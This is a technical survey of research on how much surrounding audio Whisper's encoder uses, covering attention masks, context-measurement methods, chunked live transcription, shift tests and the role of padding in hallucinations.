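Judging by the Earnings22 figures, words cut at borders can account for only part of the failure. A full window has one internal border with 15-second blocks, two with 10-second blocks and five with 5-second blocks. Dividing the added WER by the number of borders gives 1.3, 1.2 and 5.6 percentage points per border. If borders only caused errors in the words they cut, these three figures should be about equal. The first two are, but the third is more than four times as large as either.

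A border could cause errors in more of the transcript if it made the decoder lose its position in the audio. Jia and colleagues found that their decoder repeated words and whole phrases at chunk borders, but never when it had the full recording. However, their decoder had to start transcribing before the later chunks arrived, whereas Whisper's normally has the whole window.

Silent blocks seem a weaker explanation. An eight-second recording leaves four of the six 5-second blocks with only padding, and the decoder may make errors when it receives vectors that carry no trace of the speech. But the same recording leaves two of the three 10-second blocks silent, and the 10-second version still reached 3.39%. The 5-second version's error rate also rose more on Earnings22, by 28.2 points against 23.7, although the Earnings22 windows should contain far less padding.

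The retraining itself may have been too limited. Common Voice recordings are mostly single sentences lasting a few seconds, so the encoder was trained on little speech that runs across several blocks. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a model whose audio encoder started from Whisper-large-v3 and was changed to attend within much shorter, 2-second blocks. That model reached a WER of 1.8% on LibriSpeech test-clean, the same figure that the report lists for Whisper-large-v3. It had far more training, and a large language model replaced Whisper's decoder. The language model can combine information from all the blocks, which may make up for the encoder's inability to attend across them.

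Several experiments could separate these explanations for turbo:

- Sort the errors by their distance from the nearest border. Cut words predict that errors cluster there.
- Delay each recording slightly so that the borders fall in pauses. If cut words are the problem, the WER should drop.
- Fill the windows with speech from several recordings, which gets rid of the silent blocks.
- Let each block use a limited stretch of earlier audio, and lengthen it until the WER recovers.

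The last one would not by itself limit how far back information can come from. If a block may attend to the final second of the previous block, that second already contains information from the rest of the previous block by the second layer. The limit would hold only with something like Jia and colleagues' separate versions, applied to the past instead of the future.

### What a retrained model can show

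If a retrained model transcribes well under a mask, the permitted context is enough for a model of that kind. The block-causal version of turbo shows that a position can do without anything beyond the end of its 5-second block, though its results are worse by 0.39 points on LibriSpeech and 1.34 on Earnings22. The original turbo may still use later audio all the time, and retraining may have taught the masked copy to get the same information from somewhere else. Finding out what the original uses requires experiments on the original model.

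Even the loss of accuracy from a mask is uncertain, because retraining also changes accuracy. When Durmus and colleagues retrained turbo with 15-second blocks on five languages, the WER for French and German went down. Blocking attention is unlikely to have helped, so the extra training in those languages probably did. The change measured in English also combines the effects of the mask and the retraining. A copy retrained on the same data without a mask would separate the two, but the paper reports no such copy.

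Restricted attention has become a common design choice, but such designs don't show that Whisper itself is local. In *BrainWhisperer*, Boccato, Olak and Ferrante (2026) adapted a Whisper model with a 6-layer encoder to turn signals from electrodes in the brain into text. Citing EllenaR's post, they limited attention in the lower layers to a window around each position, reasoning that the signals for moving the mouth and tongue depend mostly on what is close in time. Their formula multiplies the attention weights by 0 or 1. The paper doesn't give the window's width, and it is inconsistent about which layers have windows. The main text puts them in the first three, but the appendix puts them in every layer up to the one that predicts phonemes, which is the fifth according to the main text.

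Boccato and colleagues write that the windows improved accuracy, but give no figures. They also describe phoneme-selective features as a property of Whisper's early layers, but EllenaR found such features in the upper two layers of Whisper tiny and could find none recognisable by ear in the lower two. Boccato and colleagues' encoder receives brain signals and has had new training, so its success is not evidence about how the original Whisper encoder handles sound.

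*Voxtral Realtime* (Liu, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a Mistral AI model that restricts attention more severely. Its 32-layer encoder was trained from scratch, without Whisper's weights, and each position can attend only to itself and the preceding 15 seconds. Information relayed from layer to layer could come from as far back as 32 × 15 seconds, or 8 minutes. The encoder uses no later audio, but the decoder waits for a set delay before it writes a word, which gives it some. With a 480 ms delay, the average WER over ten English test sets was 8.47%, against 8.39% for Whisper. With a 240 ms delay, it was 9.95%.

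So an encoder can work without later audio if it is trained to do so and the decoder waits about half a second. This suggests that the trouble Durmus and colleagues had with a mask that hides later audio came from adapting Whisper's existing weights, not from the nature of speech. The comparison is loose, since Voxtral's decoder alone has 3.4 billion parameters, several times as many as all of turbo.

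## Measuring how much surrounding audio a position depends on

Another way to study the original encoder is to change the audio while leaving the weights and attention alone. Meng, Goldwater and Tang developed two measurements from this idea in *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*. One removes audio, and the other calculates how sensitive a vector is to very small changes in the audio. Both work on any layer of any model without transcripts.

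### Removing distant audio

The truncation method runs the model twice. The first run processes the full recording of T frames, and the second processes only the frames from t − W to t + W. The researcher then compares the two vectors at position t:

d([f(x_1, …, x_T)]_t, [f(x_{t−W}, …, x_{t+W})]_t)

Here f is the model up to the chosen layer, and the subscript t selects the vector at that position. The distance d can be the ℓ2 (straight-line) distance between two vectors, or a loss of performance, such as the rise in errors of a classifier that identifies phones (individual speech sounds) from the vectors. Meng and colleagues average the result over all positions in a dataset and repeat the test for wider and wider windows. The effective context is roughly the width at which this average levels off.

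The window is symmetric, so a vector that used three seconds of earlier audio and nothing later would appear to depend on three seconds on each side. Whisper's encoder also takes a fixed 30 seconds of input, so the removed audio has to be replaced, usually with silence. The remaining audio has to stay at the same place in that input, or its position codes will change too.

### Measuring sensitivity

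The Jacobian method removes nothing. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, here the rate at which each number in a position's vector changes with each number in an input frame. Meng and colleagues combine these rates into the influence of frame τ on position t:

s(t, τ) = √( Σ_k Σ_d (∂h_{t,d} / ∂x_{τ,k})² )

The k-th number in frame τ is x_{τ,k}, and the d-th number in the vector at t is h_{t,d}. They then add up the influences of all pairs with the same time shift σ, over every position t and every recording n:

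S(σ) = Σ_n Σ_t s_n(t, t + σ)

Dividing by the total makes the values of S add up to 1 over the window. With frames 20 ms apart, S(−25) is the share of influence that comes from the frame half a second earlier. Contextualization, defined as 1 − S(0), gives a single number for comparing layers. It is 0 when a vector depends only on the frame at its own time and approaches 1 when that frame has almost no influence.

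Here is an invented encoder with one number per input frame and two per output vector. It is linear, so its derivatives are the same for any sound.

| Shift σ | Derivatives | Influence | S(σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06, 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| −1 | 0.24, 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.60, 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| +1 | 0.24, 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| +2 | 0.06, 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The influences add up to 2.0, so S(0) is 0.5 and the contextualization is also 0.5. If the five frames centred on position t have the values 3, 1, 2, 2 and 1, the full vector is (2.16, 2.88). Truncating to one frame on each side gives (1.92, 2.56), which is 0.4 away from the full vector. Keeping only the centre frame gives (1.20, 1.60), which is 1.6 away.

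The two methods can disagree. If the outermost frames had been 3 and −3, their contributions would have cancelled, and removing both would have left the vector unchanged despite their influence. In a real, non-linear model, the derivative can also be close to zero even though removing the audio would change the result. For example, a loud noise may switch a feature fully on, so that making the noise slightly louder has almost no effect, but removing it would switch the feature off.

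Contextualization also doesn't show how far away the influence comes from. An encoder scores 0.5 whether half its influence comes from the two adjacent frames or from all over a ten-second window. Thinly spread influence is as easy to miss in the full curve as in an attention map. Meng and colleagues used a window of five seconds on each side, or about 501 shifts, of which 300 are more than two seconds away. If each of those 300 had a share of 0.0005, they would look like zero on a plot but add up to 15% of the influence.

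They considered reporting the width that contains a fixed share of the influence, but rejected it because the result depends on both the share chosen and the window size. Contextualization also depends on the window size, but they found its trends across models and layers more stable. For tracing errors, the width is still more useful, as long as the researcher states the share and window size used.

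Computing the exact Jacobian takes one backward pass through the model for each number in the output vector, which is 384 passes per position for Whisper tiny and 1,280 for turbo. Covering all 1,500 turbo positions in one recording would take 1.92 million passes, but a sample of a few dozen positions would be feasible. Using random combinations of the output numbers instead of each number in turn would reduce the number of passes further, since the squared result equals s² on average.

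### How much context HuBERT uses

Meng and colleagues applied truncation to the base version of HuBERT, a 12-layer encoder trained on 960 hours of audiobooks, without transcripts, to predict hidden stretches of the audio. Like Whisper, it produces a vector every 20 ms. They left it unmodified and tested it on newspaper sentences read aloud, averaging 7.8 seconds. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier to identify phones from full-context vectors and then gave it vectors from truncated audio.

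The phone error rate was close to its full-context value once the window reached 2 seconds, while the ℓ2 distance leveled off at 4 seconds. These appear to be total widths, equal to 1 and 2 seconds on each side. Meng and colleagues conclude from the larger figure that HuBERT's effective context is about 2 seconds in each direction. HuBERT was trained on stretches of up to 15.6 seconds, so it could have learned to use more.

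They also used the Jacobian method to compare tasks. They trained three 6-layer models on the same speech, one to track pitch, one to classify phones and one to classify words. The pitch model used the least context and the word model the most. In all three, the influence was roughly symmetric and fell quickly with distance from the centre, which supports the symmetric window that truncation assumes.

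The influence curve for HuBERT's upper layers was about as narrow as the phone model's and much narrower than the word model's. In HuBERT and two similar encoders, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, contextualization rose from layer 1 to layer 7 and then levelled off. Layers with more context generally gave better phone and word classification, although wav2vec 2.0's last two layers were an exception. The small supervised models used more context than the pretrained ones but still made slightly more errors.

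If HuBERT needs only about 2 seconds on each side, it should work on live audio without retraining. Meng and colleagues tested this at layer 9, using the phone classifier they had already trained:

| Audio available to HuBERT | Phone error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole recording | 11.9 |
| All earlier audio and 400 ms of later audio | 12.5 |
| 2 s of earlier audio and 400 ms of later audio | 13.7 |

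The last row is 1.8 percentage points worse than the first, although the paper's introduction gives the loss as 1.5. Either way, audio from more than 2 seconds back helped a little. *AVTR-1* (2026), a paper on live video avatars, also reports that HuBERT's features degrade severely with less than 400 ms of future audio. The avatar system could not wait that long, so its developers retrained HuBERT to reproduce the model's full-context vectors from chunks of 525 ms.

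These results are only a rough guide to Whisper, which learned from transcripts and has a decoder. The task comparison suggests that an encoder trained to produce words might use more context than HuBERT does. But Whisper's decoder can supply context from the words it has already written, as Mohebbi and colleagues found for French homophones, so the encoder may need to supply less.

### The missing measurement on Whisper

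Meng and colleagues left measuring Whisper to future work, and nobody seems to have published the measurement since. The closest substitutes come from neuroscience, where researchers use Whisper's vectors to predict the brain activity of people listening to speech. *Mind the Gap* (2025) varied the length of audio given to Whisper large models and got the best predictions with 16 seconds.

Whisper's effective context may differ from the 16-second window that best predicts brain activity, because the best window also depends on how the brain uses context, and a vector may keep changing after the predictions stop improving. The choice of position also matters. In a similar set-up, *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025) used windows of 0.5 to 30 seconds with the first large Whisper model and kept only the last vector of each window. That vector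 has no later audio to draw on, so this design can only test how much earlier audio matters.

### A proof that every vector changes

Krichli, Raj and Keshet (2025) adapt Whisper to live transcription in *WhisperRT*, the first version of which called the system CarelessWhisper. Their theorem states that cutting off the end of an input changes the encoder's output vector at every remaining position.

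The proof looks at one attention step. Let a be the weighted average of the values before the new audio arrives, and b the weighted average of the values at the new positions alone. If the new positions receive a share p of the attention weight, the output becomes

(1 − p)·a + p·b

and the change is p·(b − a). The softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly zero, so p is always above zero. Krichli and colleagues conclude that the attention outputs differ, and therefore that the final vectors differ.

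Neither step strictly follows. The change is zero if b equals a, and the later parts of a network can produce the same output from two different inputs. Exact equality would be rare, so the theorem almost always holds for real recordings. But it would also hold for an encoder whose vectors changed only in the tenth decimal place, so it provides no evidence about effective context.

A second result in the same appendix limits the size of the change. If no value vector is longer than ε and the new audio takes a share p of the attention weight, the output changes by at most 2ε·p. For example, if the longest value vector has length 1, the output changes by at most 0.02 when the new audio takes 1% of the weight, and by at most 1.0 when it takes half. This justifies some of the interest in attention maps, because a low weight on distant audio limits its direct effect.

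However, the derivation assumes that the queries, keys and values at the earlier positions have not changed. This is true in the first layer, where those positions still contain the convolutions' output. By the second layer, the vectors at those positions have changed, so the limit no longer applies.

The comparison also differs from ordinary use of Whisper because the theorem's shorter input has fewer positions. In ordinary use, padding replaces the missing speech with silence, which can receive attention weight.

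### Transcribing in short chunks

Live transcription systems give some idea of how much the changes matter, because they must output words before later audio arrives. Krichli and colleagues adapted Whisper to a block-causal mask, whose blocks match the chunks of arriving audio, by training small add-on matrices on 960 hours of audiobooks. They trained a separate model for each chunk length and made the first chunk 600 ms long. When the chunks after that are 300 ms long, a position in those chunks has at most 300 ms of later audio.

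They also tested two systems that leave Whisper's weights unchanged, Simul-Whisper and Ufal-Whisper. The table gives the WER on LibriSpeech test-clean, the audiobook test set that Durmus and colleagues used for their masks.

| Chunk length | Retrained base | Retrained small | Retrained large-v2 | Simul-Whisper large-v2 | Ufal-Whisper large-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | 12.11 | 8.21 | 7.76 | 13.63 | 78.40 |
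| 100 ms | 10.63 | 7.69 | 6.33 | 7.87 | 27.64 |
| 200 ms | 9.58 | 6.91 | 5.92 | 5.61 | 11.26 |
| 300 ms | 9.04 | 6.35 | 5.29 | 4.57 | 7.50 |
| Whole recording, original model | 5.00 | 3.40 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.70 |

Longer chunks helped every model in the table, which fits with the 400 ms that HuBERT needs. Even with 300 ms chunks, the retrained large-v2 made almost twice as many errors as the original did with whole recordings. That gap includes any errors added by the retraining and the live decoding method.

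On clear speech, Simul-Whisper had a lower WER than the retrained large-v2 at 200 and 300 ms. On LibriSpeech's harder test set, the retrained model did better, with 10.74% against Simul-Whisper's 11.21% at 300 ms. Simul-Whisper's good result on clear speech may be because it encodes the audio again whenever a chunk arrives, so the vectors for a sound from a second ago can draw on all the audio since. The retrained model doesn't change a vector once its chunk is complete.

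Ufal-Whisper also re-encodes the audio each time, but it writes a word only when two successive transcriptions agree. Its WER at 40 ms was 78.40%, compared with 13.63% for Simul-Whisper, though both use the same unmodified large-v2. A live system's WER therefore depends heavily on its rule for when to write a word, so WER alone can't measure how much audio the encoder's vectors depend on.

### Words cut at chunk edges

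In *Simul-Whisper*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested their system with 1-second chunks on 11 test sets in eight languages. The system keeps some of the earlier audio and its transcript, adds the new chunk, pads the audio to 30 seconds and runs Whisper. It stops and waits for another chunk if the position with the most cross-attention weight for the next token is within 12 positions (240 ms) of the end of the audio.

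A 1-second chunk can still end in the middle of a word, and Whisper may then guess the rest. Wang and colleagues trained a small detector on 100 hours of English audiobooks to catch these cut-off words. At each encoder position, it computes a number from the vector and adds it to a running total. When the total crosses a threshold, the detector marks the end of a word and subtracts the threshold from the total. If the audio ends without such a mark, the system discards the last word and transcribes it again when the next chunk arrives.

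The table shows how much the average WER rose, in percentage points, compared with giving the same models whole recordings.

| Model | With the detector | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| base | 7.68 | 7.74 |
| small | 3.23 | 4.86 |
| medium | 1.46 | 2.83 |
| large-v2 | 2.34 | 3.65 |

The paper's abstract gives the average loss as 1.46 points across languages and model sizes, but that figure is for the medium model alone. The average over all four models is 3.68 points.

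The detector removed between 1.3 and 1.7 points of the loss for the three larger models, so cut words caused at least that much, and more if the detector missed some. Those errors come from losing part of the word, so they would occur even if the encoder's vectors were perfectly local.

For English audiobooks, the remaining loss was small. On test-clean, large-v2 had a WER of 3.79% with whole recordings, 3.89% with 1-second chunks and the detector, and 4.03% without the detector. So for clear English speech, Whisper seldom needs much more than a second of later audio to get a word right. These results are better evidence about the original model than most of the mask experiments, because Whisper normally receives speech followed by padding. But they only concern later audio, since the system kept earlier audio from chunk to chunk.

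The error rate for Portuguese rose far more, from 6.63% to 12.30%. This may mean Whisper needs more context in a language it transcribes less well. The detector was also trained only on English, and Wang and colleagues suggest that weaker models handle short, randomly cut audio less well.

Figures from the two papers should not be subtracted from each other. Krichli and colleagues list 2.70% for large-v2 on whole test-clean recordings, while Wang and colleagues measured 3.79% for the same model and test set. That difference is larger than many of the effects discussed here.

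### Withholding later audio from Whisper-small

Sharon and colleagues' end-of-turn study doesn't use the decoder, so no rule for writing words can affect the result. Their classifier used the vectors from layer 6 of Whisper-small. Restricting each vector to audio up to the end of its own 160 ms chunk lowered the classifier's score by about 0.07, to 0.888.

The labelling helps to explain the loss. Sharon and colleagues counted any position within 200 ms before or after the end of a turn as correct. In the restricted condition, a position 180 ms before the end has access to at most 160 ms of later audio, which doesn't include the pause after the turn. With full context, it has access to that pause. Some of the 0.07 loss may therefore occur because the position needs only a few hundred milliseconds more audio, and running the test with chunks of 320 and 640 ms would show how much.

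They also checked whether the classifier could succeed just by learning where in an example the turn usually ended. A baseline that used only each position's relative place scored between 0.47 and 0.59, so position explains little of the result.

In the HuBERT test, Meng and colleagues trained their phone classifier on full-context vectors and reused it on truncated ones. Any extra errors could mean that the information was gone, or that it was still there in a form the classifier hadn't learned to use. Sharon and colleagues appear to have trained a separate classifier for each condition, so their loss is closer to a measure of missing information, at least of the kind a linear classifier can find.

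The result can depend on which layer is measured. With full context, the end-of-turn score for Whisper-small was highest in layers 5 to 9 and fell at the last layer. When later audio was missing, XLS-R, another multilingual encoder, scored 0.861 at layer 18 of 24 and 0.670 at its final layer. Whisper's decoder uses the final layer, so a result from layer 6 doesn't directly describe the vectors used to produce a transcript.

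### Choosing a distance and a threshold

Anyone measuring Whisper's effective context will have to choose how to compare two vectors. An ℓ2 distance of 5 is large for a vector of length 10 but small for one of length 100, so it helps to divide the distance by the length of the original vector. Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, ignores length, so it is zero if a vector doubles in length without changing direction.

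No single threshold suits every model. *Quieter Than the Room* (2026) used cosine distance to measure how far disturbances to the audio moved the output of eight encoders, including unmodified Whisper medium and large-v2. The distances for one version of wav2vec 2.0 were about a thousand times smaller than those for the other encoders, so a threshold that worked for Whisper would have made that model look unaffected by any of the disturbances.

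That comparison also averaged each recording's vectors over time before measuring the distance. Averaging is reasonable for judging a whole recording, but it hides local effects. If a change shifts the vectors at 25 of 1,500 positions by the same amount and leaves the rest alone, the average shifts only one-sixtieth as far. Measuring effective context requires comparing the vectors position by position.

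A researcher could compare the effect of truncation with the usual distance between vectors at neighbouring positions, which are 20 ms apart. If removing everything beyond 2 seconds moves a vector by only a tenth of that distance, the effect is small compared with the normal change over 20 ms of speech. A shift of ten times that distance would be hard to ignore.

*Stride-k Subsampling* (2026), a paper on shortening Whisper's encoder output without retraining, compared nearby positions in five Whisper sizes from tiny to large-v3, both after the convolutions and after the last layer. It used centred kernel alignment, which scores how closely the pattern of similarities within one set of vectors matches the pattern in another. Because this score describes whole sets, a reference scale for a single vector would need to use plain distances instead, and to leave out padded positions. The paper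 sampled positions at random from all 1,500, and in short recordings many of those would have fallen in the silent padding.

Whatever the distance, an average over a dataset can hide the cases that matter for tracing errors. If 95% of positions need half a second of context and 5% need ten seconds, the average curve will flatten early, but the 5% may include the word that Whisper got wrong. Reporting the spread across positions, or at least the few per cent that need the most context, would reveal these cases.

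A vector can also change a lot without affecting the transcript. The decoder uses the encoder's vectors only through the keys and values of cross-attention, so a change that barely alters those has little effect. Cross-attention then averages over many positions, which dilutes a change at any one of them. The decoder also normally writes the token with the highest score, so a change in the scores affects the transcript only if a different token then scores highest. HuBERT's phone errors settled at half the window width that its vectors needed, which fits this pattern.

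If Whisper is choosing between only two tokens, "fifty" with a score of 5 and "fifteen" with a score of 3, the softmax gives "fifty" a probability of 0.88. Removing distant audio might narrow the gap between the scores from 2 to 0.5, which would lower that probability to 0.62, but Whisper would still write "fifty". If the original gap had been only 0.1, a much smaller change could have produced "fifteen". Recording the token's probability along with the transcript would reveal the drop from 0.88 to 0.62, which doesn't affect the WER.

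Krichli and colleagues plotted such probabilities for unmodified Whisper as one recording arrived in 100 ms steps. The sentence began "she had your dark suit", and they supplied the first two words and tracked the scores for the third. With 0.7 seconds of audio, ending the transcript was still the most probable option. From 0.8 seconds until the plot stops at 1.0 seconds, "your" was the most probable. Their theorem implies that every earlier encoder vector changed with each step.

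## Moving the audio within the 30-second window and changing the padding

Truncating a recording to remove distant audio can also change three other things in Whisper. Suppose a recording contains 8 seconds of speech, and a researcher wants to know how much the vector at 5.2 s (position 260) depends on sound more than a second away. The quickest method is to give Whisper only the audio from 4.2 to 6.2 s. The moment of interest then falls 1 second into the window, at position 50, so it gets a different position code. The silence after the speech grows from 22 to 28 seconds. If the loudest sound was in the discarded part, the floor in the log-mel normalisation also drops. A change in the vector could come from any of these or from the missing audio.

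*Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026) crops audio this way to predict brain activity. It runs unmodified Whisper base on short segments cut around words and keeps only the first vectors of the window, such as 110 for a 2.2-second segment. These vectors may predict brain activity well, but they could differ from those Whisper would compute for the same word in the middle of a longer recording.

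### Four designs

The table applies four designs to the 8-second example. In each one, the researcher compares the vector for the sound at 5.2 s with the original vector.

| Design | Speech kept | Position of the vector | Silence before and after | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 to 8 s | 260 | 0 s, 22 s | |
| Silence the surroundings in place | 4.2 to 6.2 s | 260 | 4.2 s, 23.8 s | surrounding speech, replaced by silence |
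| Crop and move to the start | 4.2 to 6.2 s | 50 | 0 s, 28 s | surrounding speech, position and silence |
| Keep the clip and prepend 4 s of silence | 0 to 8 s | 460 | 4 s, 18 s | position and where the silence lies |
| Drop the padding | 0 to 8 s | 260 | none | the silent tail |

Silencing the surrounding audio in place is the right way to measure effective context. Cropping is useful mainly for comparison with it. Both versions contain the same two seconds of speech, so any difference between their vectors must come from the speech's position or the arrangement of the silence.

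Adding silence before the speech keeps all the speech but removes the same amount of silence from the end. Trying several delays helps to separate the effect of moving the speech from the effect of changing the silence around it. If 0.2 seconds of added silence changes the vector as much as 10 seconds does, the cause is probably the presence of silence before the speech, not the distance the speech has moved.

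### The shift test

The shift test turns the prepending design into a measurement:

1. Compute the spectrogram of a short recording, padded to 30 seconds.
2. Delay the audio by n × 20 ms. To do this, insert 2n silent mel frames at the start and delete 2n from the padding at the end. Editing the finished spectrogram leaves the normalisation floor unchanged.
3. Run the encoder on both versions.
4. For every position i that contains speech, compare the delayed version's vector at i + n with the original's vector at i, using cosine similarity.
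5. Average over the speech positions of many recordings and plot the result against n, with a separate curve for each layer.

Immediately after the convolutions, the similarity should be exactly 1 for every speech position except position 0, where the convolutions originally had no earlier frames to use. A lower value at any other position suggests a mistake in the alignment.

The position codes then lower it. Each code consists of pairs sin(iω) and cos(iω) for a fixed set of frequencies ω. Multiplying the codes for positions i and i + n pair by pair and adding the products gives

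Σ_k cos(nω_k)

This depends on n but not on i. With the frequencies in OpenAI's code, the cosine similarity between two of tiny's position codes is about 0.97 when they are one position apart and 0.5 when they are one second apart. The encoder's input therefore becomes less similar to the undelayed input as the delay grows, and the later curves show whether the layers preserve or remove that difference.

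A low similarity between the shifted and original vectors may only mean that the encoder adds position information to an otherwise unchanged representation of the sound. In that case, the difference between the two vectors would be nearly the same for every sound at a given pair of positions. A researcher could also train a phone classifier on the original vectors and check whether it still works on the shifted ones.

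High similarity after the delay doesn't show that the vectors are local, because the whole clip moves together and a vector that depends on the entire sentence still has that sentence around it. The shift test measures dependence on absolute position, so effective context needs a separate test.

*Speaking Clearly* (2025), a paper on compressing speech with a simplified Whisper encoder, argues that the sound /a/ should have the same representation wherever it occurs, and hypothesises that absolute position codes prevent this. Training can reduce a model's dependence on absolute positions. *SHAPE* (2021) describes doing this by adding a random offset to the position codes for each training example, so that the model cannot rely on them. Whisper's training had no such step, but words would have occurred at many different times within its 30-second training segments.

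*Moonshine v2* gives its encoder no position codes, so delaying the input by whole positions should change only the vectors close enough to the start for the added silence to affect them. That would make it a useful comparison for Whisper.

### Delays that fall between positions

A 10 ms delay is a different test because it moves the audio by one mel frame, while encoder positions are two frames apart. Position 150 normally depends on frames 298 to 302. After the delay, it depends on the original frames 297 to 301, and position 151 depends on the original frames 299 to 303. No position receives exactly the original frames 298 to 302, so the similarity would fall even in an encoder without position codes, and a plot in 10 ms steps may zigzag. A 5 ms delay changes the mel frames themselves, so the researcher has to insert the silence into the waveform.

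Zolkepli (2026), in *Where Words Begin and End*, tested such delays on a version of Whisper large-v3 fine-tuned on call-centre speech. The model was then trained on 47 hours of hand-marked recordings to predict when each word starts and ends. Zolkepli added 5, 10 or 15 ms of silence before each clip in the test set of TIMIT, a collection of read English sentences, and measured how far 22,050 predicted word boundaries moved.

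The encoder's vectors must contain information about timing within a 20 ms slot, because delaying the audio by 10 ms moved 72.0% of the predicted boundaries by 7.5 to 12.5 ms. If the vectors recorded only which slot contained a boundary, every prediction would have moved by either 0 or 20 ms, but only 1.3% moved by about either amount. The average error hardly changed, from 10.51 to 10.57 ms.

With a 20 ms delay, 87.2% of the boundaries moved by 17.5 to 22.5 ms. A delay of one whole position leaves the convolutions' output for the speech almost unchanged, so the new position codes or the added silence must have affected the other 12.8% of the predictions.

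These results may not apply fully to the original Whisper, since the training changed the encoder as well as the decoder. In a separate run, Zolkepli froze the encoder and trained only the decoder, which raised the average error on TIMIT from 10.5 to 12.3 ms. Repeating the delay tests on that version would show how much of the fine timing was already in the encoder before the alignment training.

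### Moving speech in unmodified Whisper

Nobody seems to have published a shift test on the vectors of an unmodified Whisper model. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) does show how the transcripts respond to a delay, although that wasn't its purpose. Unmodified Whisper models transcribed 6,267 synthetic recordings of short phrases in 83 languages, first as they were and then with 2 seconds of room tone (faint background noise) added on each side. The room tone before the speech moves it 100 positions later.

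| Model | Phrases recovered, original clip (%) | With room tone on both sides (%) |
|---|---|---|
| large-v2 | 63.6 | 63.4 |
| large-v3 | 69.8 | 68.5 |
| large-v3-turbo | 68.0 | 67.0 |

The delay and the noise together lowered the share of recovered phrases by at most 1.3 percentage points. More phrases may have changed than this difference suggests, because some may have become correct while others became wrong. Counting the clips whose transcripts changed would show whether this happened.

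Zolkepli also tested 2 seconds of digital silence on each side as a control, expecting no effect because Whisper pads every input. But Whisper adds its padding at the end, whereas silence before the speech moves the speech to later positions. This control therefore tests whether shifting the speech changes the transcript.

An informal 2025 test on a personal blog inserted pauses of 7 and 13 seconds between two sentences. In the heat maps, the decoder's cross-attention moved with the second sentence to its new time. This is encouraging, but the post doesn't measure timing error and uses only two sentences. It shows that the decoder could still find the speech, but not whether the encoder's vectors changed.

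### Removing the padding

Removing the padding harms transcription far more than moving the speech does. Jeffries and colleagues tested unmodified Whisper tiny.en, the English-only version of tiny, on the 2,611 LibriSpeech test-clean recordings of 30 seconds or less. With padding, the WER was 5.21%. Without padding, the input is shorter and uses only some of the 1,500 position codes. Using the first codes gave a WER of 107.38%, and using the last ones gave 18.45%.

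A WER can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors, and Jeffries and colleagues saw many repetitions near the ends of the transcripts. The two unpadded versions contained the same speech, so the position codes alone changed the WER by 89 percentage points. With the last codes, the speech ends where a full window normally ends, whereas with the first codes, an 8-second recording stops at position 399. The decoder may have kept generating text in that case because neither silence nor the end of the window marked the end of the speech.

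Padding with a little silence doesn't solve the problem. *WhisperFlow* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2025), which describes a system for live transcription, varies the padding on LibriSpeech recordings but doesn't give the model size for this comparison.

| Padding | WER (%) | Text added after "who uttered them," in one example |
|---|---|---|
| To 30 s | 4.8 | none |
| None | 9.7 | "A new adventure" |
| 1 s | 11.1 | "The" |
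| 5 s | 8.3 | "The poor wretch! The poor" |

One second of padding gave a higher WER than no padding, and with five seconds the WER was still well above normal. The penalty is much smaller than the 107.38% for tiny.en, so it must depend heavily on the model or the decoding settings.

Removing the padding seems to cause errors mostly because the decoder keeps generating text after the speech ends, rather than because it misrecognises the speech. In *NPUsper*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested unmodified Whisper base on 250 LibriSpeech samples. None of the transcripts contained hallucinations with full padding, but 34.4% did without it. When they deleted the extra text that ran past the reference transcript, the WER came close to the padded result. So the unpadded vectors still contained nearly everything the decoder needed to transcribe the spoken words.

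They may still have lost other information. *Audio System One Model* (2026) describes a system that recognises emotions from Whisper large-v3's encoder features, without using Whisper's decoder to write text. Its average score on unfamiliar datasets was 0.047 lower with no padding than with a fixed 30-second window, which is a noticeable loss given that the finished system scored 0.433. Failure to end a transcript can't explain the loss, because the system doesn't write one. Using the shortest window of 10, 20 or 30 seconds that fitted the clip lowered the score by only 0.009.

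Retraining can remove much of the dependence on padding. *Voxtral* (2025), a report on Mistral AI's speech and text models, compares versions trained with and without 30-second padding, with the encoder's weights free to change. Removing the padding barely affected the WER on English but worsened it by 0.5% on French, and the final models kept the padding. The original Whisper's trouble with short inputs is therefore probably due more to the inputs it was trained on than to a need for 30 seconds of input.

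### What the silent tail does

The padded positions contain no speech, but their vectors may contain information about it, since EllenaR's map of Whisper tiny showed these positions attending back to the end of the speech. The decoder can use those vectors through cross-attention. They might signal that the speech has ended, absorb attention without harming the output, or hold information about the words themselves.

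The text that Whisper adds when the tail is missing supports the first two possibilities. Lee and colleagues found that cross-attention tends to jump backwards in the audio when the model begins to hallucinate, whereas it moves forwards for spoken words. Without a tail, there is no audio after the last word, so attention can only return to the speech.

WhisperFlow replaces most of the tail with a half-second sound, called a hush word, added to the end of the recording. Wang, Xu and Lin started with random audio and adjusted it until Whisper wrote the correct transcript and then stopped. They left Whisper's weights unchanged and trained a separate hush word for each of the base, small and medium models. Silence or white noise of the same length did not work. The complete system, which also shortens the decoder's search, had a negligible loss of accuracy in their tests.

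The hush word occupies only 25 positions, so the decoder doesn't need hundreds of silent positions to stop at the right point. But it may not work the same way as silence, since longer hush words caused hallucinations of their own, especially after short recordings. Wang, Xu and Lin took the idea from an attack called Muting Whisper, which puts a trained 0.64-second sound before the speech and makes the model write nothing. That sound could act through the encoder's vectors or directly on the decoder.

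Silent stretches inside a recording may matter too. *DiCoW* (2025) adapts Whisper to transcribe one chosen speaker and masks the positions where that speaker is silent. The paper reports that such gaps can cause hallucinations and instability during training. To address this, it renumbers the position codes so that the speaker's positions are consecutive. In the blog test with long pauses, by contrast, the decoder could still use the silent positions.

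Whisper often outputs words when a recording contains no speech, so silence alone is not a reliable stop signal. The effect of silence after speech might depend on how much information from the speech the padded vectors contain. Durmus and colleagues' retrained turbo transcribes LibriSpeech well with no such information in its silent blocks, but the original model might need it.

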